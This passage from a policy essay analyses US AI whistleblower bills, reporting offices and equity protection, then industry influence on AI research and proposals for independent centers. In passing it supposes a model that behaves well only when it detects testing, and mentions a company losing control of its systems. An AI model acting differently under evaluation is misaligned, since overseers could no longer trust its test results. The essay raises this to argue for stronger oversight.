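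S. 1792 protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not reports of the danger itself. An employee who alerts a regulator while the company is still investigating might therefore have no protection, even though early warnings are the most useful. The law should protect both kinds of report, and a drafter could easily make that change.

The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. If a developer lies in a safety report that California requires, an employee could use S. 1792 only by showing that the lie also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), lists reports about state AI laws among the gaps. Adding the words "or state" would solve most of the problem.

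The Great American AI Act draft does not cover reports of danger. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this a serious defect, because California and other states already protect employees who report violations of law. Trahan's office has signaled that it may be willing to change this. Obernolte might be too, since he helped introduce the House version of S. 1792, which has the broader standard.

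### Who can report, and to whom

S. 1792 protects independent contractors as well as employees, which is a clear improvement on SB 53. It also applies to any employer whose business affects commerce, so it could protect engineers at a hospital that uses AI, not only those at an AI developer.

But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Sayidali and colleagues therefore count unpaid testers and academics among the people all three proposals leave out. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so its staff could not treat OpenAI as their employer under S. 1792 if OpenAI removed them for reporting a danger. Staff of a paid evaluation firm have a similar problem because the firm employs them and the developer is only the firm's customer.

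A better definition would protect anyone who learns of a danger through authorized work on a developer's systems, regardless of who pays them. It would also treat closing an account, ending access or canceling a testing contract as retaliation. An academic with an ordinary account would still need a safe harbor, because this law would cover only people the developer had authorized to work on its systems.

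S. 1792 protects people who report to a manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a congressional committee. They don't have to tell the company first. The list is clearer than California's, but it leaves out journalists. Chambers could take her warning to a newspaper because federal employees may usually give the press information that is not classified or secret by law. An AI engineer who did the same would have no protection under S. 1792.

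A drafter could reasonably start with official recipients, who can receive confidential details without passing them to competitors. The law could then allow public disclosure as a last resort, as the EU does when an authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. The list of recipients should also include outside evaluators the developer has brought in. Otherwise an employee in Tomek Korbak's position would have to argue that METR was "working for" OpenAI.

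### Proof, deadlines and remedies

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up, so many cases depend on who has to prove what. S. 1792 takes its burden-of-proof rules from a federal law that protects airline workers. Those rules divide the burden as SB 53 does, with the heavier part on the employer, and there is little reason for a new law to divide it differently.

The deadlines in S. 1792 need more work. A whistleblower first complains to the Labor Department and can go to federal court, with a jury, if the department has not decided within 180 days. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* praises this route because it avoids long administrative delays. It gives the time limit as at least three years, but that limit is for going to court. The airline law gives workers only 90 days to make the initial complaint, and the bill adopts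 that law's procedures without setting a different limit. An employee who waited six months might lose the right to sue. Adding a sentence that gives people a year to complain would prevent this.

A successful whistleblower would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. Reinstatement is worth less if the employee's old team no longer trusts them. The doubled pay may also be much less than the value of the employee's shares. Someone who earns $300,000 a year, for example, would receive $600,000 plus interest for a year out of work.

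S. 1792 also has no fine for retaliation, so a company that loses pays only the person it harmed. Gitau and colleagues list penalties as one of five areas to amend. A fine should depend on the company's revenue, since California's $10,000 maximum would not influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

S. 1792 should also copy SB 53's rule on temporary orders, so that an employee can get the job back before the case ends.

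### Contracts that keep people quiet

Under S. 1792, no contract can waive the rights in the bill, and an employer cannot force a whistleblower into arbitration before they seek relief. Bullock and Arnold consider this important because even an unenforceable agreement can frighten people into silence.

Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals still act too late. A former employee could defeat a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, but only after deciding to speak and perhaps paying a lawyer. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The report found that broad agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

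The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars companies from imposing agreements that obstruct reports to the agency, even if the agreements never silence anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. An AI law could include the same ban, name an agency to enforce it, and require companies to tell current and former staff which parts of their old agreements no longer apply.

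The OpenAI exit agreements are a good test of any draft. S. 1792 would have let Daniel Kokotajlo report a danger to Congress whatever he had signed. But he put his equity at risk by refusing to sign, and the bill's list of protected acts, which covers giving information and helping with investigations, does not mention refusing an agreement. The bill would also have left OpenAI free to enforce a promise never to criticize the company in public. To prevent a repeat, a law should bar companies from requiring silence about risks in exchange for pay or shares that someone has already earned.

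### Equity and rewards

It is unclear whether canceling equity would count as retaliation under the proposals. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment," which gives a former employee a good argument that it would. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might still treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. They recommend adding one sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation.

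That sentence should also cover shutting a whistleblower out of share sales, which can make the shares almost worthless without canceling any. The court should be able to order the company to restore any canceled shares and let the whistleblower take part in the next sale, so that nobody has to estimate what the shares were worth.

S. 1792 offers no reward for reporting. At the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent, the reward from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million, so the reward would have replaced 5 to 15 percent of that amount. But the SEC pays rewards only when it collects more than $1 million, so under its rules a $1 million penalty would earn no reward.

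| Penalty collected | Reward at 10 percent | Reward at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $18 million, the SEC penalty under Rule 21F-17 | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |
| $30 million, for one violation lasting 30 days at $1 million a day | $3 million | $9 million |

For an award to match $2 million in lost equity, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million at the highest rate and $20 million at the lowest. If an employee believes there is a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to be nearly $27 million at the highest rate for their expected award to be $2 million.

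The last row of the table uses the penalties in the Great American AI Act draft, which are up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Daily penalties could make rewards large enough to matter, though regulators seldom collect the maximum.

There is some evidence that rewards bring in information. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million, although a few very large awards raise the average. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* reports that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70 percent of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers and profits when they win. The figure also comes from fraud cases, where there is a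 large sum of stolen money to share, while a dangerous AI model may not have made any money yet, which could leave nothing to share.

A whistleblower paid a share of penalties would also get nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law, though the danger standard is meant to encourage such reports. Congress could instead set up a fund that pays a fixed amount, perhaps $500,000, for a report that leads a developer or the government to correct a serious danger. Outsiders could qualify too, as they do at the SEC, so a red-teamer without a salary would have some reason to take the risk.

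Protecting whistleblowers' equity should come before offering rewards. It costs the government almost nothing and helps everyone who reports in good faith, including the many whose reports will never lead to a penalty. Rewards should be an addition for people who face losses a court cannot reverse, such as the loss of a career in a field with few employers.

### The office that receives reports

S. 1792 does not create an office to receive AI reports. The Labor Department would decide whether an employer had retaliated, but it has no special expertise in judging whether a model can design a pathogen. Employees would have to work out for themselves which official was "appropriate" to receive a report about such a danger. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to good practice by Ganz and Koch (2026), includes requirements for the receiving agency among its seven groups of recommendations.

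The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious home for the office because its staff already test unreleased models. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the center would get $100 million a year and new powers to regulate. But it has depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models, so its managers might hesitate to pursue a complaint. It is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, as Bullock notes. A separate office with its own budget, a director on a fixed term and a direct line to Congress could borrow the center's testers without answering to its managers.

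#### Staff who can judge a technical claim

The office would need people who have trained or tested large models. If an engineer reports that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, a lawyer could record the claim, but someone has to know which transcripts to ask for, whether the sample is large enough, and what else could explain the result. Many people with that experience will have friends at the companies concerned or own shares in them, so the office should require staff to sell the shares and stay out of cases that involve a recent employer.

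To act on what it learns, the office also needs at least the power to demand test records from the developer and a written answer within a set time. It should request records on several subjects at once, because a demand for a single obscure file could reveal who made the report.

#### Secure channels and anonymity

The European AI Office's encrypted form and private inbox are a good model. Before the form opens, the office should instruct people to use a personal device off their employer's network and to remove hidden data that could identify them from documents. The office should never forward a report's original wording to the company, which could identify the writer by comparing the style with years of internal messages.

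Reporting anonymously makes a later retaliation case harder to prove, because the employee has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had reported. The office can help by issuing a dated receipt with a private code. An employee who later loses their job can use the code to prove that they made the report and when. If the law offers rewards, it could follow the SEC, which lets people with a lawyer claim one without first giving their name.

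#### Advice before disclosure

An employee often needs help before deciding whether to report. They may not know whether the danger is specific enough, whether they count as a contractor, or which documents they can lawfully copy. The office's investigators should not give this advice, because their duty is to investigate and they cannot promise to disregard what they hear. Congress could fund independent lawyers, whose conversations with clients are confidential. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, already offers guidance to employees of advanced AI companies, but a small private group cannot be an entire industry's only source of help.

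#### Trade secrets and classified matter

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting a suspected violation of law, so an engineer who gave an official a trade secret to report a lawful danger might not be immune. S. 1792 would restrict what an employer could do to the engineer at work, but it does not clearly prevent a trade secret lawsuit. A new law should extend the immunity to every report the new law protects. It should also keep those reports out of public records, with more careful cross-references than Illinois used.

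The office should collect as little information as it can. A test result and a description of the method will normally be enough to begin with, and staff should refuse model weights or source code unless they have no other way to check the claim.

Classified information needs a separate route. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act," and uploading classified documents to an ordinary web form is usually a crime. The office should warn people of this on the form before they upload anything, and direct them to an officer with a security clearance and a secure room, or to the inspector general of the agency involved. Without that route, people who work on military uses of AI would have a right to report dangers to national security but no safe way to submit the evidence.

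### Leaks, false alarms and trust

Companies have good reason to worry about secrets reaching a rival or a foreign government. Bullock and Arnold accept that an excessively broad law could let a resentful employee steal secrets with impunity. But S. 1792 does not protect disclosures to competitors or foreign intelligence services, so anyone who gave them secrets would face the same penalties as before. The bill might prevent some thefts, because it protects employees who report weak security around advanced models. The office itself is a greater risk because it would hold descriptions of unfixed flaws, which is another reason for it to collect little and delete what it no longer needs.

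The law must protect people who are reasonable but wrong, so the office is certain to receive some false alarms. Handling them should not require a large staff. If the office received 200 reports a year and spent an average of three working days on each, it would need about 600 days of work, or fewer than three full-time specialists. Ten times as many reports would require fewer than 30. A mistaken report could harm a company more if it became public, so the office should keep an allegation confidential until it has checked the main facts.

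The effect on trust inside companies is harder to judge, and nobody has measured it at AI companies. Managers may share less with staff if they think anyone could report it, and safety work depends on people discussing bad results openly. But employees who fear dismissal for speaking are unlikely to be doing that now. A large reward might also tempt an employee to save up evidence for the government when telling a colleague would have fixed the problem. The SEC reduces this temptation by letting people report inside the company first and counting their tip from that date if they contact the agency within 120 days. An AI law could include the same rule.

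### Federal protection in exchange for state law

The Great American AI Act draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. It would spare laws that apply to every industry, which should include New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5. Bullock expects the draft to override the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and probably others, including a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Courts have never interpreted "specifically regulating" in a law of this kind, so it is uncertain exactly which laws the draft would override.

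If Congress blocks state AI laws, whistleblowers could lose more than the special protections in SB 53. In December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center and nine other organizations, joined by Kokotajlo and others, wrote to congressional leaders against any such exchange. Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), argues that state AI laws define what employees can report. A Californian's right to report violations of a state AI law is worth little if that law is no longer in force.

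The signatories support S. 1792 but do not want Congress to pass it in exchange for preempting state AI laws. Their argument was stronger in 2025, when Congress was considering preemption without federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The 2026 draft would create federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and admit auditors, and employees could report breaches of these duties. Bullock thinks replacing the three state safety laws with a strong federal version would be a reasonable compromise, but that the draft blocks so much else that it would do more harm than good.

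On whistleblowing alone, the draft would leave a safety engineer in California worse off. The engineer could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and would gain a federal right to report violations, which the engineer already has under state law. A contractor in California, or an employee in a state with weak protection, might be better off. Congress can protect all of these workers by adopting the danger standard from S. 1792 and stating that the new law leaves every state whistleblower protection in force.

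## How industry money and computing shape AI research, and the case for independent centers

Whistleblower laws can bring out what a company already knows about its systems. Finding out what nobody knows yet takes money, computing power and trained people, and AI companies have far more of these than universities do. Critics of this imbalance want research centers that do not depend on any developer. Their argument has five steps:

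1. Academic AI research depends on industry.
2. That dependence changes what researchers study or find.
3. Society needs some findings that are free of industry's influence.
4. Existing bodies do not produce enough of them.
5. Centers with public or philanthropic money would.

The evidence is best for the first step and thinnest for the last.

### How much universities depend on industry

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

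A researcher with four GPUs can do a lot of useful work. If each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, together they can run an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. They can't fully retrain it by the usual method, which takes more than a terabyte of memory, but they can adjust a small part of it. That is enough to check whether a dangerous skill comes back after light retraining. However, the researcher can't test a developer's claim about how a leading model's behavior changed during training, because that would mean repeating the training.

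These figures are two years old, and the gap has probably grown. The computing that developers used to train notable models was doubling roughly every five months. At that pace it would have increased about 28-fold in two years.

University budgets have grown much more slowly. In a group of 57 American computing departments, median research spending rose by about 50 percent between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, most of the growth went to the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while at the 25th percentile it hardly changed. The National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of computing research, kept its total funding steady in fiscal year 2025 but made about 20 percent fewer new grants. The share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. These conditions make a company's offer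 harder to refuse, though they don't prove that universities turned to companies instead.

Companies can also outspend governments. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to Chesterman and Loy (2026) in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

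New AI researchers have increasingly gone to work in industry, where the money is. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index reported that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022, and 20 percent took academic ones. In 2011 the two shares were about equal.

Still, not all academic AI research depends on industry. A mathematician who studies why neural networks learn may need little more than a laptop, and Buolamwini and Gebru exposed faults in commercial face analysis using access anyone could buy. The dependence is greatest in research on the most advanced models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that groups without industrial-scale computing may be able to study smaller models or more efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the leading systems.

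### Who has ties in social media research

The most detailed evidence that industry shapes research on technology comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and related journals. They searched public records for disclosable ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. A tie was disclosable if an author had worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with its employees recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Those rules cover the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

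| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers in which a reader could find any tie to a company | 20% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie, whether or not the paper mentioned it | 49% |
| Papers that declared no competing interests but had a disclosable tie | 42% of 227 |
| Authors with a disclosable tie | 21% |
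| Academic editors with a disclosable tie | 34% of 80 |
| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% of 82 |

At least about half of the papers had industry involvement, but a reader who searched every paper would have found signs of it in one in five.

A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Researchers who published most in these journals were also the most likely to have company ties, and those with six or more papers in the sample almost always had them.

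Some of the editors who decide what gets published also have these ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with a disclosable tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Journals expect editors to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper, but 11 percent of the papers handled by editors with industry ties came from recent co-authors. The study found no such cases among editors without ties.

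Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is much less certain than the others because it depends on anonymous reviewers being similar to the few who agreed to be named.

#### A difference in topics

The researchers sorted the papers into five topics based on the work they cited. Industry ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behavior and social network analysis. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which studies how a network's structure affects what happens on it.

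Experiments on why people share false headlines often lead to advice for users or warning labels. Studies of how a platform spreads those headlines may lead to demands that the company change its product, which could cost it far more. Papers on misinformation sharing averaged half as many citations as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar total citations.

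The study measured authors' ties to companies and the topics they studied, but not whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. It also cannot show that company money caused the difference in topics. Companies may have supported people who already studied misinformation, and research on networks may need less help from a company because some of it uses mathematical models or public data.

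The definition of a tie is broad enough to include someone who publishes research about Facebook two years after writing a paper with a Microsoft employee. But the public records missed most company funding. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in public sources. The team has kept its data private to protect the people in it, so outsiders cannot check how it classified a particular paper.

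Even critics find industry ties hard to avoid. Two of the study's four authors disclosed that Google or Meta had paid for their accommodation at conferences, and that their research center had received funding and computing credits from Microsoft.

### How a company can influence research without fraud

The same four researchers had already described how this influence might work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, then doesn't interfere with their work. Drug companies did this with treatments for irregular heartbeats, supporting researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Some of those researchers became prominent because of the funding. Such selection will tilt the published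 record toward the company even if every scientist is honest.

A researcher's choice of statistical test can have a similar effect. Meta's own researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being as real under a significance cutoff of 10 percent, twice the usual 5. In joint studies of the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics used a stricter method that corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. One of these studies estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. After the correction, the result's significance value was 7.6 percent, so it did not count as significant, though it would have passed the cutoff Meta used for well-being.

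The comparison shows why readers should ask whether a company applies the same standard to benefits and harms. It does not prove that anyone planned the difference, since correcting for many outcomes is good practice and different teams made these choices.

In AI, some of the pressure may come from researchers' career plans. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, suspects that junior safety researchers hold back criticism of leading developers, and has heard of people joining safety fellowships mainly to get a job at one of these companies quickly. These are one critic's impressions, but a junior researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic or OpenAI does have a reason to avoid criticizing them.

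Companies have more direct power over their own staff. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru objected and soon lost her job. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper was published anyway and became famous, but if she had agreed to withdraw it, readers would not have known about it.

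### Company authors in language-technology papers

Language technology is the branch of AI behind chatbots, and its researchers publish mostly at conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers from the conferences, workshops and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65 percent of the papers. That share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35 percent at EMNLP, one of the leading conferences, and 18 percent at workshops.

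Fewer than 3 percent of all the papers had only company authors. About nine in ten papers with a company author therefore also had one from a university or another nonprofit, so company involvement has grown mostly through collaboration.

Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, which is stricter than ordinary usage. A Google engineer who lists Google as an employer has disclosed the connection. The count also leaves out grants, free computing and past jobs, so a professor whose laboratory is funded by a company looks independent. It doesn't measure whether the findings were biased. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that the association require a conflict-of-interest statement when authors submit a paper, as many journals do. This would cost almost nothing and would let later researchers count the conflicts that authors declare.

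### The comparison with tobacco

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known historical comparison in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). Its title plays on the Whitecoat Project, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They argued that large technology companies use research funding as tobacco companies did:

- to appear socially responsible
- to influence universities' events and decisions
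- to influence the questions that individual scientists ask
- to find academics who are receptive to the industry's views.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. They also asked readers to imagine a large health policy conference where tobacco companies fund the event and many of its speakers. The comparison was to the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeat the thought experiment in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

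Tobacco research has a direct comparison of the conclusions reached by authors with and without industry ties, which AI research still lacks. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on secondhand smoke. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others.

The comparison with tobacco research has limits. Many uses of AI are clearly beneficial, so a company-funded study that finds a benefit is much more believable than a tobacco company's study of smoke. And while tobacco companies denied that their products were killing people, the leaders of several AI companies warn that theirs might.

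Those warnings have led some people to suspect the opposite bias, that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that company salaries do not explain the fear. The evidence would be stronger if the survey had also asked about grants and past collaborations, since the social media study shows that many academics without company jobs have other ties to industry.

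Casper and colleagues found undisclosed industry ties in AI policy too. In a 2024 article calling for AI policy based on scientific evidence, 5 of the 17 authors did not list their roles at companies that regulation might affect. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. The article later included a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not identify those affiliations.

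One of the five, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California report that recommended outside testing and whistleblower protection. Readers therefore cannot infer someone's position from a tie to a company, but they still need to know about the tie to judge the argument.

### What carries over to AI

The finding on hidden ties probably applies to AI research too. Google, Microsoft and Meta are important in both fields, and because AI research does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, it is unlikely to have fewer hidden conflicts than *Nature* or *Science*.

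The finding on topics is less certain to carry over to AI research. Only Meta can change what millions of Facebook users see and measure the effect, so social media researchers often need its help to run the most convincing experiments. AI researchers can question a chatbot through an ordinary account, or download an open-weight model and alter it, so academics have more freedom to choose subjects that are awkward for companies. But their experiments often need much more computing, which gives companies another way to influence them. Marciniak warns that free cloud credits may steer researchers toward topics that suit the provider's platform, an effect that is plausible but has not been measured.

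Companies' own research shows signs of a similar pattern. Chesterman and Loy cite a 2025 analysis by Strauss and colleagues, which found that corporate AI research concentrates on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and gives less support to studying problems that appear in use, such as bias. This finding does not show that company-funded academics make the same choices.

Researchers could directly test whether industry money changes what academics find about AI. They could take several hundred papers on the harms of AI, have people who cannot see the authors' names classify the topics and conclusions, and compare papers with and without industry ties. Until someone does this, the evidence for such an effect comes mainly from other industries.

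### Which findings need to be independent

Independence from industry matters most when a result could cost a company money and other people cannot easily check it. Most AI research does not need to be independent. If Google publishes a faster way to train a model, other engineers can try it and see whether it works.

Facebook employees, for example, published a study in which banning several important accounts at once reduced hate speech. The study may be right, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed. If a company tested ten useless measures at the usual 5 percent cutoff, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result by luck. Readers who see only the success cannot tell how many other measures the company tested.

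Better disclosure would solve part of this problem cheaply. Journals could check authors' declarations against public records and require companies to register experiments before running them. But disclosure only helps readers judge existing studies, so research that no company wants to fund would still need another source of money.

### Whether existing bodies are enough

Nobody has worked out how much independent AI research would be enough, so this part of the argument depends on judgment. Universities have academic freedom but often lack the computing and long-term funding. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have the expertise, but can examine unreleased models only under agreements that a developer can end. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public cannot see what is happening at the leading companies, and that one could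 lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. Benton was about to join METR, but wrote that no single organization could solve the problem.

The best reason to doubt that new centers are necessary is that government institutes already have technical staff and public money, and developers have let them test unreleased models. For dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons, a government institute may be better suited than any independent center, because it can use classified information and its staff can warn ministers directly.

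Government AI institutes have a weakness, which is that a government can change what they study. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A security institute may have good reasons for this choice, but another organization then needs to test for bias, such as whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to some ethnic groups.

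The gap is probably largest for long-term studies of AI products in ordinary use. Finding out how a chatbot affects teenagers, patients or office workers over five years would take steady funding and several kinds of expertise. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for it, and most academic grants end too soon.

### Why computer scientists are not enough

A center that employed only computer scientists would struggle with many of these questions. Casper and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to say hateful things about a group, but the model may still show subtler bias in the ideas it associates with that group. Recognizing which associations do harm often takes knowledge from outside computer science.

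Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI hiring tool treats applicants in India fairly. A computer scientist can send the tool thousands of matched applications and count the rejections, but someone first has to decide which groups to compare. Debates about fairness in Western countries focus largely on race and gender. In India, which has 22 official languages, caste, religion and language matter too. Applicants may not state their caste, but a surname or home village can suggest it, and these clues vary by region.

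A sociologist who studies caste would know which details to change in the applications, and an Indian lawyer would know which differences are illegal. People who have faced caste discrimination may notice clues that both miss. Without this help, the auditor could compare the wrong groups and declare a biased tool fair.

Or suppose a warehouse company uses AI to assign tasks and set the pace of work, and its staff want to know whether the system is safe and lawful. A computer scientist can check how well the system predicts the day's orders. But Marciniak notes that automation can remove dangerous tasks and also speed up the work that remains, so a system that predicts orders accurately could still lead to injuries.

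To find out, the center would need an occupational health specialist to interpret injury records and interview workers. An economist could compare the warehouse with similar ones without the system. In the EU, a labor lawyer would also have to check whether the employer informed and consulted the workers as the law requires, which no test of the software alone could show.

Teams that mix disciplines work more slowly, and their members often disagree about what counts as proof. A small center might employ computer scientists and statisticians permanently and hire other specialists for each audit. Those specialists should help choose the question, because it is too late to compare different groups once the results are in.

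### The case against new centers

An independent center would start far behind the companies it studied, which have the systems, the user data and many of the best researchers. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, for example, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work they did at DeepMind. Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities cannot compete with corporate laboratories at the frontier. They recommend that universities concentrate on judging the quality of research, keeping reliable records of how it was produced, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. A center could follow the same advice by testing models, which takes much less computing than building them.

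Working with a company can also produce findings that outsiders could not reach. In the studies of the 2020 election, academics could examine what happened when Facebook and Instagram changed what users saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to end such projects, and they accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not get otherwise and helps academic ideas reach real products.

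But the election studies also show why someone else should check the results. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the academic who observed the project called this "independence by permission." It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, some of which reduced such content during the study period. The published papers did not mention them, so readers could not tell that the platform was operating under unusual conditions. A center without access to Meta's systems could not have run these experiments, but it could have pressed Meta for a list of platform changes without worrying about losing a place in the project.

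#### Other funders have agendas

Replacing company money with public money also replaces company influence with government influence. Chesterman and Loy write that the US government has used research funding to enforce ideological compliance at universities, and that other governments may do the same. A center that depended on a single ministry could face the same pressure.

Philanthropy is not neutral either, and in AI safety it is unusually close to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Douglas calls Open Philanthropy by far the largest funder of AI safety and says it has never directly funded campaigns to pause AI development. A former chief executive of the funder later joined Anthropic, as did Joe Carlsmith, who had led one of the funder's research teams. Carlsmith left to help design the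 character of Anthropic's Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

Douglas expects the pull toward the companies to grow as Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation give more money to safety research. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares may sincerely want to know whether Anthropic's models are dangerous, but would lose money if the answer scared customers away. A center that took the donation would have a tie to disclose.

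These objections weaken the case for relying on any one kind of funder more than they weaken the case for having some researchers whose funders are not AI companies. A health ministry and a technology company may both want to influence a study of medical chatbots, but they are unlikely to want the same result. If researchers with different funders reach the same conclusion, readers have more reason to believe it.

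#### The money might do more elsewhere

A new center would use money, chips and engineers that could go to other uses. Writing about AI spending in general, Marciniak says public authorities should compare its benefits with those of other uses of the same resources, including health and education.

Allen and Taufer found that, in states that historically receive less federal research money, the median major research university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research. The median for similar universities in other states was $14.9 million. A center that cost $30 million a year would use about as much money as five typical universities in the first group spend on all their computing research. It would probably also hire some of their best people. Public money increasingly goes to large projects at well-funded institutions, and a single national center could make this worse.

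Small grants to many universities would support a wider range of ideas and make it harder for one director or funder to decide what everyone studies. But ten teams with four GPUs each cannot run an experiment that needs forty at once, and none could easily employ lawyers, doctors and security staff. A center therefore makes the most sense for work that needs shared equipment or a permanent team from several fields, while grants are a better use of the money for most other work.

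### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

A center also needs people who know how developers train and test the largest models, and most of these people work for the developers. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, published an open letter asking them to leave those companies.

Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that employees' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that these employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also rejects the idea that each company must win because its rivals would be less responsible.

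Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter says the laboratory needs more people. LawZero is the best recent evidence that a large laboratory can find money outside the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that its first $30 million came from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bengio writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026. But LawZero builds its own systems, so its success would not show that a center for auditing other people's systems could raise as much.

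The usual reply is that safety-minded people do more good inside the industry. A month before Bengio's letter, Benton described this view among former colleagues, many of whom feared the systems they were building but thought that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

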